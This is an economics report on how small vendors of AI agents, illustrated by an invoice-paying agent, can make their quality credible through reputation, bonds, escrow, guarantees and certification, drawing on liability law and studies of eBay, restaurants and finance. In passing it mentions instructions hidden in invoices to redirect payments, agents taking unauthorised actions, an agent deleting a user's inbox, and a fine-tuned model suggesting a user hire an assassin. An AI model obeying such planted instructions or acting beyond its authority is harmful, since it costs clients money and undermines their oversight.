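# Reputation, Bonds, Escrow, Guarantees and Certification for Small AI Agent Vendors

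## What buyers of an AI agent cannot see, and what the law gives them

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a customer, such as paying bills or writing code, with little supervision. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next request. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that an agent's user instead sets a goal, and the software chooses the steps, calling other programs and databases as it goes. The vendor is the person or firm that sells the agent's services and is legally responsible for them. Some vendors are very large companies, such as Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Others are start-ups with a few employees and little money, and this report is about those small vendors.

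A small vendor rarely trains its own AI. It buys access to a general AI model that a large developer has trained (a base model) and builds on it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the layers: a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, then rounds of further training (fine-tuning), then filters and standing instructions that users generally do not see. Developers let downstream firms fine-tune a model on their own data. The vendor also connects the agent to the customer's systems, writes the checks that stop a doubtful action, and tests the result. Most of the agent's general skill therefore comes from the developer, but its safety in a particular job depends heavily on work the vendor did or did not do.

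The example used from here on is a small vendor that sells an agent to pay invoices for client firms. The agent reads each incoming invoice, matches it to an order, checks the supplier's bank details and sends the money from the client's account. Clients let it do this without their approval because approving every payment by hand would cancel most of the saving. The agent can pay the same bill twice, pay a forged one, or follow a fraudster's instruction, hidden in an invoice, to change a supplier's account number. A single bad payment can exceed what the client pays the vendor in a year (the next section gives figures).

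In October, Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that try to enter accounts with a customer's own login, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. The bank also warned that customers who give their credentials to an agent will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### Hidden action and hidden quality

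A client of the invoice vendor faces two problems, hidden action and hidden quality. Hidden action is a choice by the vendor that the buyer cannot observe. For example, testing every new version of the agent on a batch of forged invoices takes staff time, and a client whose bills went out correctly last month cannot tell whether anyone ran the tests. The client also cannot easily tell whether the vendor has moved to a cheaper base model. Hidden quality is a lasting trait of the vendor or the agent that the buyer cannot observe before buying, such as how good the engineers are or how often the agent misreads an account number.

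The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reward or penalty can persuade a competent vendor to run the tests, but it will not make an incompetent vendor competent. The buyer needs a way to tell vendors apart to avoid the incompetent ones.

A trial period reveals little about rare errors. If an agent misdirects one payment in ten thousand, a client that tries it on 300 invoices has about a 97% chance of seeing no error, and will learn almost nothing about the failure it most needs to know about. Watching the agent at work is also hard. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyzes these difficulties as principal-agent problems, which arise when one party delegates work to another that knows more. Economic theory usually answers such problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that all three may work poorly on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret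 and which operate at great speed and scale.

Some of an agent's quality is hidden from the vendor as well. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model then began to suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which the original model had not done. A vendor that adjusts a base model to handle invoices could likewise change the model's behaviour in areas the vendor never thought to test. Specialist testers do find such problems. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. But a client firm with one bookkeeper cannot run such tests.

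Hidden quality can damage a whole market as well as a single buyer. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show this in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), and his argument also applies to AI agents. In an invented example, half the invoice agents on sale are good and half are bad. A good one is worth $10,000 a year to a client and costs its vendor $7,000 a year to supply. A bad one is worth $2,000 a year and costs $1,000.

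Clients cannot tell good agents from bad ones, so the most they will pay for any agent is the average value, $6,000. That is less than the $7,000 a good vendor needs, so good vendors leave. Clients work out that only bad agents remain and offer no more than $2,000. If clients could tell the two kinds apart, both would sell, each at its own price, and every sale of a good agent would create $3,000 of value.

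Whether the market collapses depends on the share of agents that are good. With these figures, the average value reaches $7,000 once five-eighths of the agents are good. Above that share, good vendors can stay in business, although their worse rivals lower the price they can charge. The lemons argument therefore does not prove that a market for agents must fail, but it does show why an honest and competent small vendor would pay something to prove its quality. The vendor's word alone is not enough, because a bad vendor can make the same claim for free.

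### Why the client cannot simply sue

In principle, the right to sue protects buyers who cannot tell how careful or how good a vendor is. A vendor that expects to pay for the harm it causes will take care, and a bad vendor will find the business too expensive. Several obstacles limit this protection, starting with the contract.

Most vendors sell agents under standard software-as-a-service agreements, in which customers rent access to a program over the internet. According to *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the vendor usually commits to keeping the service available and gives some protection, often with tight limits, against data breaches and intellectual property claims. It typically disclaims all liability for the accuracy of the output. That made some sense for a chatbot whose answers a person would check, but an agent's output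 is the completed task. The article lists among its unanswered questions the case of an agent that transfers funds to the wrong recipient, which is what the invoice client fears. Customers also tend to have no right to audit the vendor's systems, while vendors keep the right to audit customers for licence compliance.

Vendors that accept liability usually cap it, often at the previous year's fees. A client can try to negotiate. Faegre Drinker suggests that vendors take responsibility for the quality of the service, as outsourcing firms do, or at least write error rates and turnaround times into the contract. Either change would give the client a stronger claim, but neither would ensure that a small vendor could pay it.

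The client must also pay to prove what the agent did and why that counts as a breach. Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points to thin audit trails and to behaviour that can differ from one run to the next on the same input. In two incidents Li discusses, one involving an agent that deleted its user's inbox, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what had happened. A client that has lost $30,000 will not spend $40,000 on lawyers and expert witnesses to recover it. A vendor that understands this can discount the threat of a suit over any loss smaller than the cost of suing.

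Limited liability then restricts what a buyer who wins a claim can collect. If the vendor is a company, its owners ordinarily risk only what they have put into it, not their houses or savings. A software firm needs little equipment and can pay out its profits as it earns them, so it may have few assets when a buyer makes a claim.

Economists call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that such a party leaves its victims partly unpaid and also takes less care to prevent harm. A firm with $50,000 in assets loses $50,000 whether it causes $50,000 of harm or $500,000, so it ignores any harm above $50,000 when deciding how much care to take.

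Suppose such a firm runs a 5 per cent chance each year of an error that costs its clients $400,000, and that a $10,000-a-year testing programme would remove the risk. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so the tests are worth buying. But the firm can lose only its $50,000 in assets, which makes its own expected loss $2,500 a year, so it skips them. It would need $200,000 in assets for the threat of a judgment alone to justify the expense. Shavell also noted that such firms engage too much in risky activities, since part of the cost falls on other people, and that they have weak reasons to buy liability insurance, because much of each premium would cover losses they would never have paid. Some insurers now exclude AI risks in any case.

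This result concerns incentives and does not predict how every small vendor will behave. Many people take care out of conscience or professional pride, or because they hope to be in business in five years. The last motive can be strong, and much of what follows is about how strong it is.

### Liability for agents in late 2026

The law is fairly settled on who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Li writes that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons, so responsibility falls on the people and companies behind them. This can include the vendor as well as the customer. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The court held that Workday and the employer using the software could both be directly liable, but it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

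The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on agents. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would have vendors register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. It was still a discussion draft in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues were writing. Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but repealed and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. An American client of the invoice vendor must therefore rely mainly on the contract and the general law of negligence and fraud.

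The European Union has gone further, but in a way that doesn't help this client much. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers only reach it over the internet. A firm that puts its own brand on an agent counts as a manufacturer. The rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

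An EU directive works through national laws, and member states are passing these at different times. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 member states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a software maker's blog post. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

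The directive removes several of the obstacles described above for the people it protects. A vendor cannot contract out of its liability to them, and courts can order it to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or lost data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data in professional use, and pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to a thing. The invoice client cannot claim because it is a company and has lost only money. A self-employed client is a natural person but could not claim for that kind of loss either. Both must rely on their contract and on other national law, which the directive does not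 affect.

Small manufacturers are not exempt. The only concession is that when a larger firm builds a small maker's software into its own product, the two can agree that the larger firm will not seek reimbursement from the small maker. An injured person can still sue either. The developer of a defective base model is also liable together with the vendor, unless it proves that the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions.

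If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If nobody can identify a responsible firm in the EU, a distributor becomes liable when it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online marketplace, but only if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the supplier.

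These rules don't ensure that a liable company has money to pay. The European Parliament and Council's directive permits but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable firm is insolvent or has ceased to exist, and it doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. Even the victims it was written to protect may therefore be unable to collect from a judgment-proof firm.

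### What a substitute would have to do

A remedy for these gaps can do up to three things. It can deter the vendor from bad conduct, such as skipping tests. It can select, by helping buyers tell good vendors from bad before they sign. And it can compensate, by paying for harm that happens anyway. A remedy that does one of these well may not do the others. The prospect of losing a sum too small to cover a client's loss may still deter the vendor, while an insurance policy that pays every claim in full may leave the vendor careless.

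The chapters ahead examine these instruments:

- Reputation gives a vendor a reason to keep its promises, because buyers who learn of a broken one take their future business elsewhere.
- A surety bond is a promise by a third party, the surety, to pay the customer if the vendor defaults, with a right to reclaim the money from the vendor.
- A posted deposit is the vendor's own money, which it locks up and forfeits on proven misconduct.
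- In escrow, a third party or a piece of software holds the client's payment until the vendor has met the agreed conditions.
- Escrowed liability is money kept back for a set period after delivery, to pay claims that appear later.
- Under a guarantee, a marketplace, an insurer or a larger firm promises to cover the buyer's loss from the vendor's service.
- Certification is a third party's statement that a vendor or an agent meets a published standard.

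## How expected future profit makes a promise credible

A vendor that expects to be in business next year has something to lose if its clients stop trusting it. Its reputational capital is the present value of the future profit it would lose, meaning what that profit is worth today after a discount for the wait and for the risk that the money never comes. Revenue alone doesn't count, because a vendor that takes in $20,000 a month and spends all of it has no profit to lose.

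### The incentive condition

Suppose a vendor can break a promise once and gain an amount G by doing so. Buyers find out with probability p, and the vendor then loses its reputational capital, V. On average the breach costs it p × V. A vendor that cares only about money keeps the promise when

G ≤ p × V.

This is the incentive condition. It has to hold every time a vendor has an opportunity to cheat, because a vendor that gets away with a breach faces the same choice next time.

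The invoice vendor charges each client $1,000 a month, half of which is profit. A single bill from a builder or a wholesaler can easily exceed the $12,000 that a client pays the vendor in a year. The vendor is about to release a new version of its agent and has promised to test it on forged invoices first. The tests cost $30,000, regardless of the number of clients. If the vendor skips them, there is a 50% chance that clients find out, for instance after the agent pays a crude forgery, and all of them leave. The vendor discounts future profit at 2% a month, or about 27% a year. This rate is steep because it includes the risk that the business ends for some other reason.

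At a discount rate of 2% a month, a constant monthly profit is worth fifty times one month's profit. An established vendor with twenty clients earns $10,000 a month, and a newcomer with one client earns $500.

| | Established vendor | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | $10,000 | $500 |
| Reputational capital (V) | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected loss from skipping the tests (p × V) | $250,000 | $12,500 |
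| Gain from skipping the tests (G) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Does the condition hold? | Yes | No |

The established vendor would run the tests even if the chance of discovery were only 6%. The newcomer stands to lose less than $30,000, so it would skip them even if discovery were certain. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would need reputational capital of $60,000, which means a profit of $1,200 a month, to make running the tests worthwhile. It is $35,000 short, and a later chapter explains how a bond can fill that gap.

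A constant $500 a month is a pessimistic assumption, since most start-ups hope to grow. Suppose the newcomer thinks it has a 12% chance of reaching $10,000 a month after two years, and will otherwise stay at $500. Its reputational capital is then just over $60,000, and the condition holds. But a client cannot see what the founders expect. Two vendors with the same single client may have very different expectations, and one that expects to close within a year has little reason to run the tests.

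The incentive condition concerns only deterrence. If the established vendor's agent sends $40,000 to a thief and every client leaves, the vendor loses $500,000, but the robbed client receives none of it.

### Why the price has to exceed the cost

The established vendor passes the test because it charges $1,000 for a service that costs $500 to supply. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined whether a promise of quality can be credible without such a margin. To remove the other reasons for honesty, they assumed that no court enforces contracts and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none buys from it again.

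Even so, firms in the model always cheat when the price only just covers the cost of good quality. If competition pushed the invoice vendor's price down to $500, the vendor would earn nothing by keeping its clients, so V would be zero and it would gain from any cut in quality that saved money. Clients who understand this offer only the price of the worst service, and they receive the worst service. The outcome is the same as in Akerlof's used-car market, but here all the sellers are equally capable and the problem comes entirely from hidden action.

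A higher price is the remedy. It also lets a cheat sell bad work for more, but the cheat collects the extra money for only one period, while an honest firm collects it in every period. Above some price, honesty is therefore more profitable, unless the cheat can expand its sales enormously before anyone notices. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the extra sales would have to exceed twenty times what an honest firm sells. Klein and Leffler thought this unlikely for most products, because a factory's costs rise steeply as it increases output. It is less unlikely for software, because a vendor can run its agent for many more clients without building anything and is limited mainly by how quickly it can sign them up.

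Klein and Leffler compared the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good conduct. They traced the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earn high wages because customers trust them with precious materials. An agent with access to a client's bank account is in much the same position.

High profits normally attract new firms, which cut prices until the profits are gone. In Klein and Leffler's model the price cannot fall, because buyers refuse to deal with a firm that charges less, knowing it would have no reason to stay honest. Firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign, a carpet cut to fit one shop, or advertising. This spending absorbs the profit until firms earn only a normal return on it. It works like collateral, and it also helps customers who do not know a firm's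 costs, because a firm that has visibly sunk a lot into its name must be counting on a large margin to earn it back.

Anything a firm can resell or stop renting provides no such assurance. Small agent vendors typically rent their computing power and their access to a base model, and can stop paying for both soon after their clients leave. They can lose the founders' time and the money they spent connecting the agent to clients' accounting systems, but clients can hardly see either.

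The model also assumes that a firm caught cheating cannot come back under a new name, an assumption that a later chapter drops.

### Early losses as the price of entry

Klein and Leffler explain what keeps an established firm honest, and *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains how a firm becomes established. Buyers in Shapiro's model judge a seller by the quality it supplied in the past, so a newcomer, which has no good record, must begin by selling good quality at the price of the lowest quality. If newcomers could charge more, someone would set up a firm, sell the lowest quality at the higher price for one period and close.

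Shapiro worked out the price in an earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980). Let c be the cost of supplying good quality, c₀ the cost of the minimum quality, and r the interest rate per period. A firm with a good name can cut quality to the minimum, collect the price less c₀ once, and leave. Or it can collect the price less c in every period. Honesty pays at least as well if the price is no lower than

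c + r(c − c₀).

Free entry keeps the price from going any higher, because at a higher price newcomers would find the early losses worth bearing and would enter in large numbers. Together, the two conditions determine the price exactly.

In a hypothetical case separate from the invoice vendor, a monthly service costs $500 to supply well and $200 to supply badly. At a discount rate of 2% a month, the price is $506. A newcomer sells its first month at $200 and loses $300. It then earns a premium of $6 a month, which has a present value of $300, so the firm breaks even over its life. An established firm's profit is therefore a return on its initial loss.

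The $6 premium assumes that buyers learn the true quality within a month. Shapiro also analyzed slower learning, which raises the premium. If quality takes a year to show, the premium in this case rises to about $80 a month, and the newcomer must sell at a loss for the whole year. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance each month of observing the true quality, the premium is $60. Buyers would be slow to learn the quality of an agent that goes wrong once in ten thousand payments. Reputation can still support good work of that kind, but clients pay more for it, and a newcomer needs enough money to survive a long period of losses. A vendor with little capital may fail during that period even if its agent is excellent.

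The premium also depends on how bad the worst service can be. If a legal standard forced every seller to spend at least $400 a month on the service, a cheat could save only $100, and the premium would fall from $6 to $2. But Shapiro noted that the standard would also remove the cheap product some buyers prefer.

### Whether a bigger vendor has more to lose

The established invoice vendor has twenty times the newcomer's reputational capital, but large vendors are not necessarily more trustworthy, because the gain from cheating can also grow with size. The larger vendor looks better here because the tests on forged invoices cost $30,000 regardless of the number of clients, so skipping them saves both vendors the same amount. Suppose each vendor had instead promised to have a person check every change to a supplier's bank details, at a cost of $1,500 per client. Dropping the check would save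 the established vendor, with its twenty clients, $30,000 against an expected loss of $250,000. It would save the newcomer $1,500 against an expected loss of $12,500. The saving is 12% of the expected loss for both vendors, so size makes no difference and even the newcomer keeps this promise.

Size does make a vendor's promise more credible when the vendor is tempted to cheat only one client out of many. Dropping the check for a single client still saves $1,500, but the larger vendor risks the business of all twenty if the cheated client can warn the others. The same reasoning applies to umbrella branding, in which a firm sells several products under one name. A customer who buys only the firm's invoice agent has somewhat more reason to trust it if the firm also sells payroll and tax agents, because a scandal over one would hurt the sales of all three.

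A larger customer base can also make discovery more likely. If each client has an independent 5% chance of noticing that the checks have stopped, the chance that at least one notices is 5% for the newcomer with its single client and 64% for a vendor with twenty. Klein and Leffler made the related point that word of mouth about a large firm reaches a buyer sooner, because the buyer's friends and relatives are more likely to have dealt with it.

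A firm that can cheat on one product can also cheat on all of them at once. If each product earns only just enough profit to keep the firm honest about that product, selling more products raises the gain from cheating and the future profit it would lose by the same amount, leaving no surplus. This helps to explain Rasmusen's result that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. A monopolist earns more than it needs to stay honest in its own market, so it can put the surplus at risk to back its promise in a second market. Rasmusen found that such a firm may be able to take over that market, because buyers will believe its promise of high quality at a lower price than its competitive rivals would have to charge. A software company that dominated accounting packages could in principle enter the market for invoice agents this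 way.

### Competition and the profit that reputation needs

Fierce competition could destroy reputations that depend on profit. Rachel Kranton argued in 2003 that firms competing for customers will cut prices until they lose the premium that makes high quality worth supplying. The established invoice vendor would start to skip the tests if its profit fell below $1,200 a month, or $60 for each of its twenty clients. Competition would have to remove 88% of its current profit to reach that point.

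Bar-Isaac's working paper *Imperfect competition and commitment* (2004), which led to a 2005 article, found that competition can either strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to supply good quality. In its model, one firm chooses between good and bad quality, and its rivals always supply good quality. More rivals mean less profit from a good name, which weakens the firm's reason to protect it. But rivals also reduce what the firm can earn with a bad name. A monopolist that loses its customers' trust can still sell at a lower price to people who have nowhere else to go, while a firm with good competitors may lose those customers altogether.

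Invented figures in Bar-Isaac's formulas illustrate the two effects. Suppose good work adds a cost equal to a tenth of the most anyone would pay for the product, bad work has 80% of the quality of good work, customers see all the firms as interchangeable, and a dollar in the next period is worth 50 cents now. The firm cheats if it has no rivals, keeps its promise if it has one to four, and cheats if it has five or more because the profit is then too small. Other figures would move these thresholds, but in this model the promise always fails with enough rivals.

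Several economists have replied that the premium can survive even strong competition. In Allen's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1984), no firm cuts its price, because customers would see that the cut made bad quality more profitable and would stop buying. Hörner (2002) reached a similar result with a model in which customers treat the price as information about the seller. In *Competition, Reputation and Compliance* (2009), Vanin found that in markets with a few large firms, low prices that rise over time can support promises of quality if quality matters enough to buyers.

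Bar-Isaac and Allen disagree because they make different assumptions about whether buyers treat a low price as a warning. Bar-Isaac assumed that buyers draw no conclusions about quality from what a firm does in the current period, and Allen assumed that they do. A client shopping for an invoice agent would find it hard to judge quality from price. A quote of $600 when others charge $1,000 could mean that the vendor skips its tests, or that it uses a cheaper base model that handles invoices just as well. Klein and Leffler acknowledged the same problem with high prices, which may only reflect an inefficient firm. Where clients cannot tell why a price is low, a careless vendor can undercut a careful one, and the worry about competition is more serious than Allen's model would suggest.

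### Evidence from eBay

The online marketplace eBay publishes its sellers' ratings, which makes it convenient for measuring what a reputation is worth. Most early studies compared different sellers' prices, and they usually found that sellers with better ratings got higher prices or sold more. But sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or have better goods.

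Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, was a postcard dealer with a net score of more than 2,000 and a single negative rating. He assembled 200 matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. Buyers received the same service either way.

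Swanson sold 63% of his lots under his established name and 56% under the new names. Across the 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he sold under the established name, or about $1.23 more on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly minus 1% to plus 19%. Some of the difference may come from his past customers, who accounted for 24% of the bidding under the established name and 11% under the new ones.

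If the invoice vendor were caught cheating but could carry on at a newcomer's prices with the same number of clients, it would lose only the 8.1% premium. On revenue of $20,000 a month, that comes to about $1,500 a month, or $75,000 in present value. Half of that is $37,500, so the incentive condition would still hold against a gain of $30,000, but only narrowly. The premium was measured on postcard sales and may not carry over to software. Even for eBay, Resnick and colleagues could not say whether it was large enough to deter cheating, because they did not know how much a seller could make by cheating or how often a seller could cheat before losing a good reputation.

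In their second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and offered another 35 matched pairs. Names with a negative rating sold 40% of their lots and names without one sold 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. The negative ratings had no clear effect on prices either. The researchers suspected that buyers looked only at the overall score beside each listing, which barely differed, and did not click through to the details. If so, a published record gives a seller a reason to behave well only when buyers see the negative ratings in it.

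In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed sellers over time and found that sales reacted strongly to the first negative rating. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before that rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings had much less effect on sales, but they arrived 25% faster than the first.

That last finding may reflect a change in sellers' behavior. Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2004 draft of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* models a market in which some sellers are reliable by nature and others succeed more often if they make an effort. An unreliable seller with a long clean record works hard because buyers believe it is reliable. Its first failure shows them that it isn't, and with no reputation left to protect, it stops trying and fails more often. The data fit this account, though buyers may also complain more readily about a seller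 who already has a complaint. The 2010 article also reports that sellers receive more negative ratings than usual just before they leave eBay, as expected if they have no future sales to protect.

The best evidence that reputation changes conduct comes from a change in eBay's rules. Until May 2008, a seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return. Many buyers withheld negative ratings for fear of this, and eBay said that sellers were retaliating eight times as often as buyers. From that month, sellers could leave only positive ratings for buyers. In the incentive condition, this raised p, the chance that other buyers would learn of bad service.

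Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, tracked about 15,000 eBay users before and after the change. They measured sellers' conduct with separate, anonymous ratings of one to five stars, which eBay had introduced a year earlier and did not alter. After the change, the average score rose by 0.058, from 4.706 to 4.764. Because almost everyone scores near the top, that was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had scored below the median improved by 0.090, and those above it by 0.032.

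The most likely explanation for the increase is that existing sellers behaved better. The researchers found no rise in the rate at which sellers left the site, and they followed the same sellers over time, so a change in who was selling cannot account for the result. The new rule applied to every seller at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and something else that happened in the same months could have contributed. But scores had been flat before May 2008 and began to rise right after.

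Klein and colleagues also read 470 negative comments that buyers had left under the old rule. The most common complaints were poor communication (43%) and goods that never arrived (38%). Many such problems are cheap for sellers to fix, and buyers notice them within days. A client whose agent pays the wrong supplier will also find out fairly soon, when the right supplier asks for its money. But a client may not learn that the vendor skipped its tests until someone sends a convincing forgery, which could take years.

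## When reputation fails to discipline a firm

The established invoice vendor tests each new version of its agent because it expects all twenty clients to leave if they learn that it skipped the tests. Suppose only two of them would leave. Discovery would then cost the vendor $50,000 of its $500,000 in reputational capital. With a 50% chance of discovery, its expected loss would be $25,000, which is less than the $30,000 the tests cost. The vendor gains by skipping the tests unless at least three clients would leave.

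Having many customers therefore does not keep a firm honest if most of them would stay after it caused harm. They may stay because the harm fell on somebody else, they never heard about it, or they have nowhere better to go. The firm may also expect to close before its customers can punish it. Researchers have measured several of these failures in finance, restaurants and online marketplaces. In the summer of 2026, break-ins by AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised the same questions about the largest AI companies.

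### When the harm falls on outsiders

A firm has less to fear from harming strangers than from mistreating its customers, because strangers have no business to withdraw. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) tested this in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, using companies that British regulators had punished for financial misconduct.

In the United States, news of misconduct often emerges over years, through an investigation, a penalty and then lawsuits, and each step can move the share price. Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange instead said nothing publicly until they had decided on a penalty, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholder lawsuits rarely followed. Armour and colleagues started with 341 cases from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 40 that involved listed companies or their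 subsidiaries and had no leaks, missing data or unrelated news that could distort the results.

For each company, they calculated how far the share price moved over three days beyond what the market's movement would predict. They subtracted the fine and compensation and treated the rest as reputational loss, meaning what the company would lose by having to do business on worse terms.

| Share of the company's market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to outsiders (14 cases) |
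|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%, which could be chance) |

In one case of harm to customers, the Lloyds subsidiary Abbey Life received a £1 million fine in 2002 and had to pay £140 million in compensation for mis-selling mortgage-linked policies. In one case of harm to outsiders, the HBOS subsidiary Bank of Scotland received a £1.25 million fine in 2004 for breaking money-laundering rules. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a small reputational loss when outsiders suffer, but the difference in share price reactions between the two groups is statistically significant.

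Armour and colleagues found no difference in losses between practices that clearly made money, such as mis-selling, and lapses such as slow handling of customers' orders. If the 2.31% loss reflected profits that the companies gave up when they stopped the misconduct, the profitable practices should have led to larger losses.

They also found that larger companies lost a smaller percentage of their value. In the main analysis, a company ten times as large lost about 0.9 percentage points less. This may be because investors already know more about large companies, so they learn less from one penalty. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers treated extreme values differently, so it is only weak evidence that size protects a firm.

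Pollution also tends to harm people who do not buy from the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices fell when companies broke environmental laws, but only by about as much as the legal penalties, leaving no measurable reputational loss. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the original period and newer data and reached the same conclusion, although Wehrly had worked on both studies.

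Polluters do lose money, but mostly through legal penalties rather than lost business. In a VoxEU column, Armour, Mayer and Polo argued that regulators should set much higher penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, since the market adds no penalty of its own when outsiders are harmed.

The invoice vendor could also harm outsiders. Suppose its agent leaks the bank details of its clients' suppliers, and fraudsters use them to trick other companies. The victims never had a contract with the vendor, and its clients have lost no money. If one client in twenty leaves because of the leak, the established vendor loses $25,000, which was the newcomer's entire reputational capital. It then has no more reason than the newcomer to spend $30,000 on preventing the leak.

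### When buyers neither return nor compare notes

A restaurant beside a motorway exit may serve most of its customers only once. If they fall ill, they cannot punish it by staying away, and they are unlikely to meet and warn the next day's customers. A chain restaurant in the same place has more to lose, because a customer who has a bad meal there may avoid every branch.

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, tested whether reputational incentives make chain restaurants cleaner. They used 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, but customers almost never saw the scores until January 1998. Inspectors could not fine a dirty restaurant and could close one only in extreme cases, such as after two consecutive scores below 60. Fear of losing customers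 was therefore the main outside pressure on most restaurants.

In January 1998, after a television exposé of filthy kitchens, inspectors began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. A tourist could now learn as much about a restaurant's hygiene as a regular customer. If chains had been cleaner because of their reputations, the grades should have reduced their lead. Company-owned chain restaurants had averaged 82.9 points, against 76.8 for all restaurants. With the grades on display, the averages rose to 92.7 and 89.6, which cut the lead by about half.

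Chains may also find it cheaper to keep a kitchen clean, but a simple cost advantage would have remained after the grade cards went up. Jin and Leslie also allowed for the possibility that chains' costs rise at a different rate as they clean more thoroughly, by comparing restaurants that had similar scores once the cards were up. Among these restaurants, the chains had still scored about 3 to 5 points higher before the cards.

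Franchised branches, which belong to independent owners, provide another test of reputation. An owner who neglects the kitchen keeps the savings, while the damage to the name spreads across the chain. Before the grade cards, franchised Burger King restaurants averaged 82.1 points and company-owned ones 87.0. Afterwards both averaged about 94. McDonald's did not fit this pattern, as its franchises were slightly cleaner than its own restaurants even before the cards. Across all chains, franchised branches were only about half a point worse after adjustment for location and type of restaurant.

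The evidence on repeat customers is less direct. Jin and Leslie expected dirtier restaurants in areas with many hotel workers, because tourists seldom return, but found cleaner ones. Areas with many recreation workers had dirtier restaurants, as expected. Other indicators were just as mixed. The ranking of neighborhoods by cleanliness is a better clue. It barely changed between the first two years of the data but changed sharply after the cards appeared. Jin and Leslie inferred that customers in some neighborhoods had known much more about their restaurants than customers in others. This inference depends on the cards then informing everyone equally.

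Reputation alone had limited success in keeping restaurants clean. Only about a quarter of restaurants had reached the equivalent of an A grade before hygiene grade cards were introduced, and only 11% belonged to a chain. In an earlier study, Jin and Leslie found that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

A large AI company is like a chain in this respect. Thousands of customers use the same model, so one customer's bad experience is a warning to the rest. The invoice vendor's clients may be a plumber, a dentist and a wholesaler who have never met, so they may not hear about each other's bad experiences. A small vendor that advertises a famous base model is closer to a franchisee. It attracts clients with the developer's name, and if it skips its own tests, the developer bears part of the damage.

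### When ratings stop telling buyers anything

Buyers who never meet can still warn each other through ratings, unless almost every rating is excellent. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a website where employers hire remote workers such as programmers and graphic designers. The share of jobs rated a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

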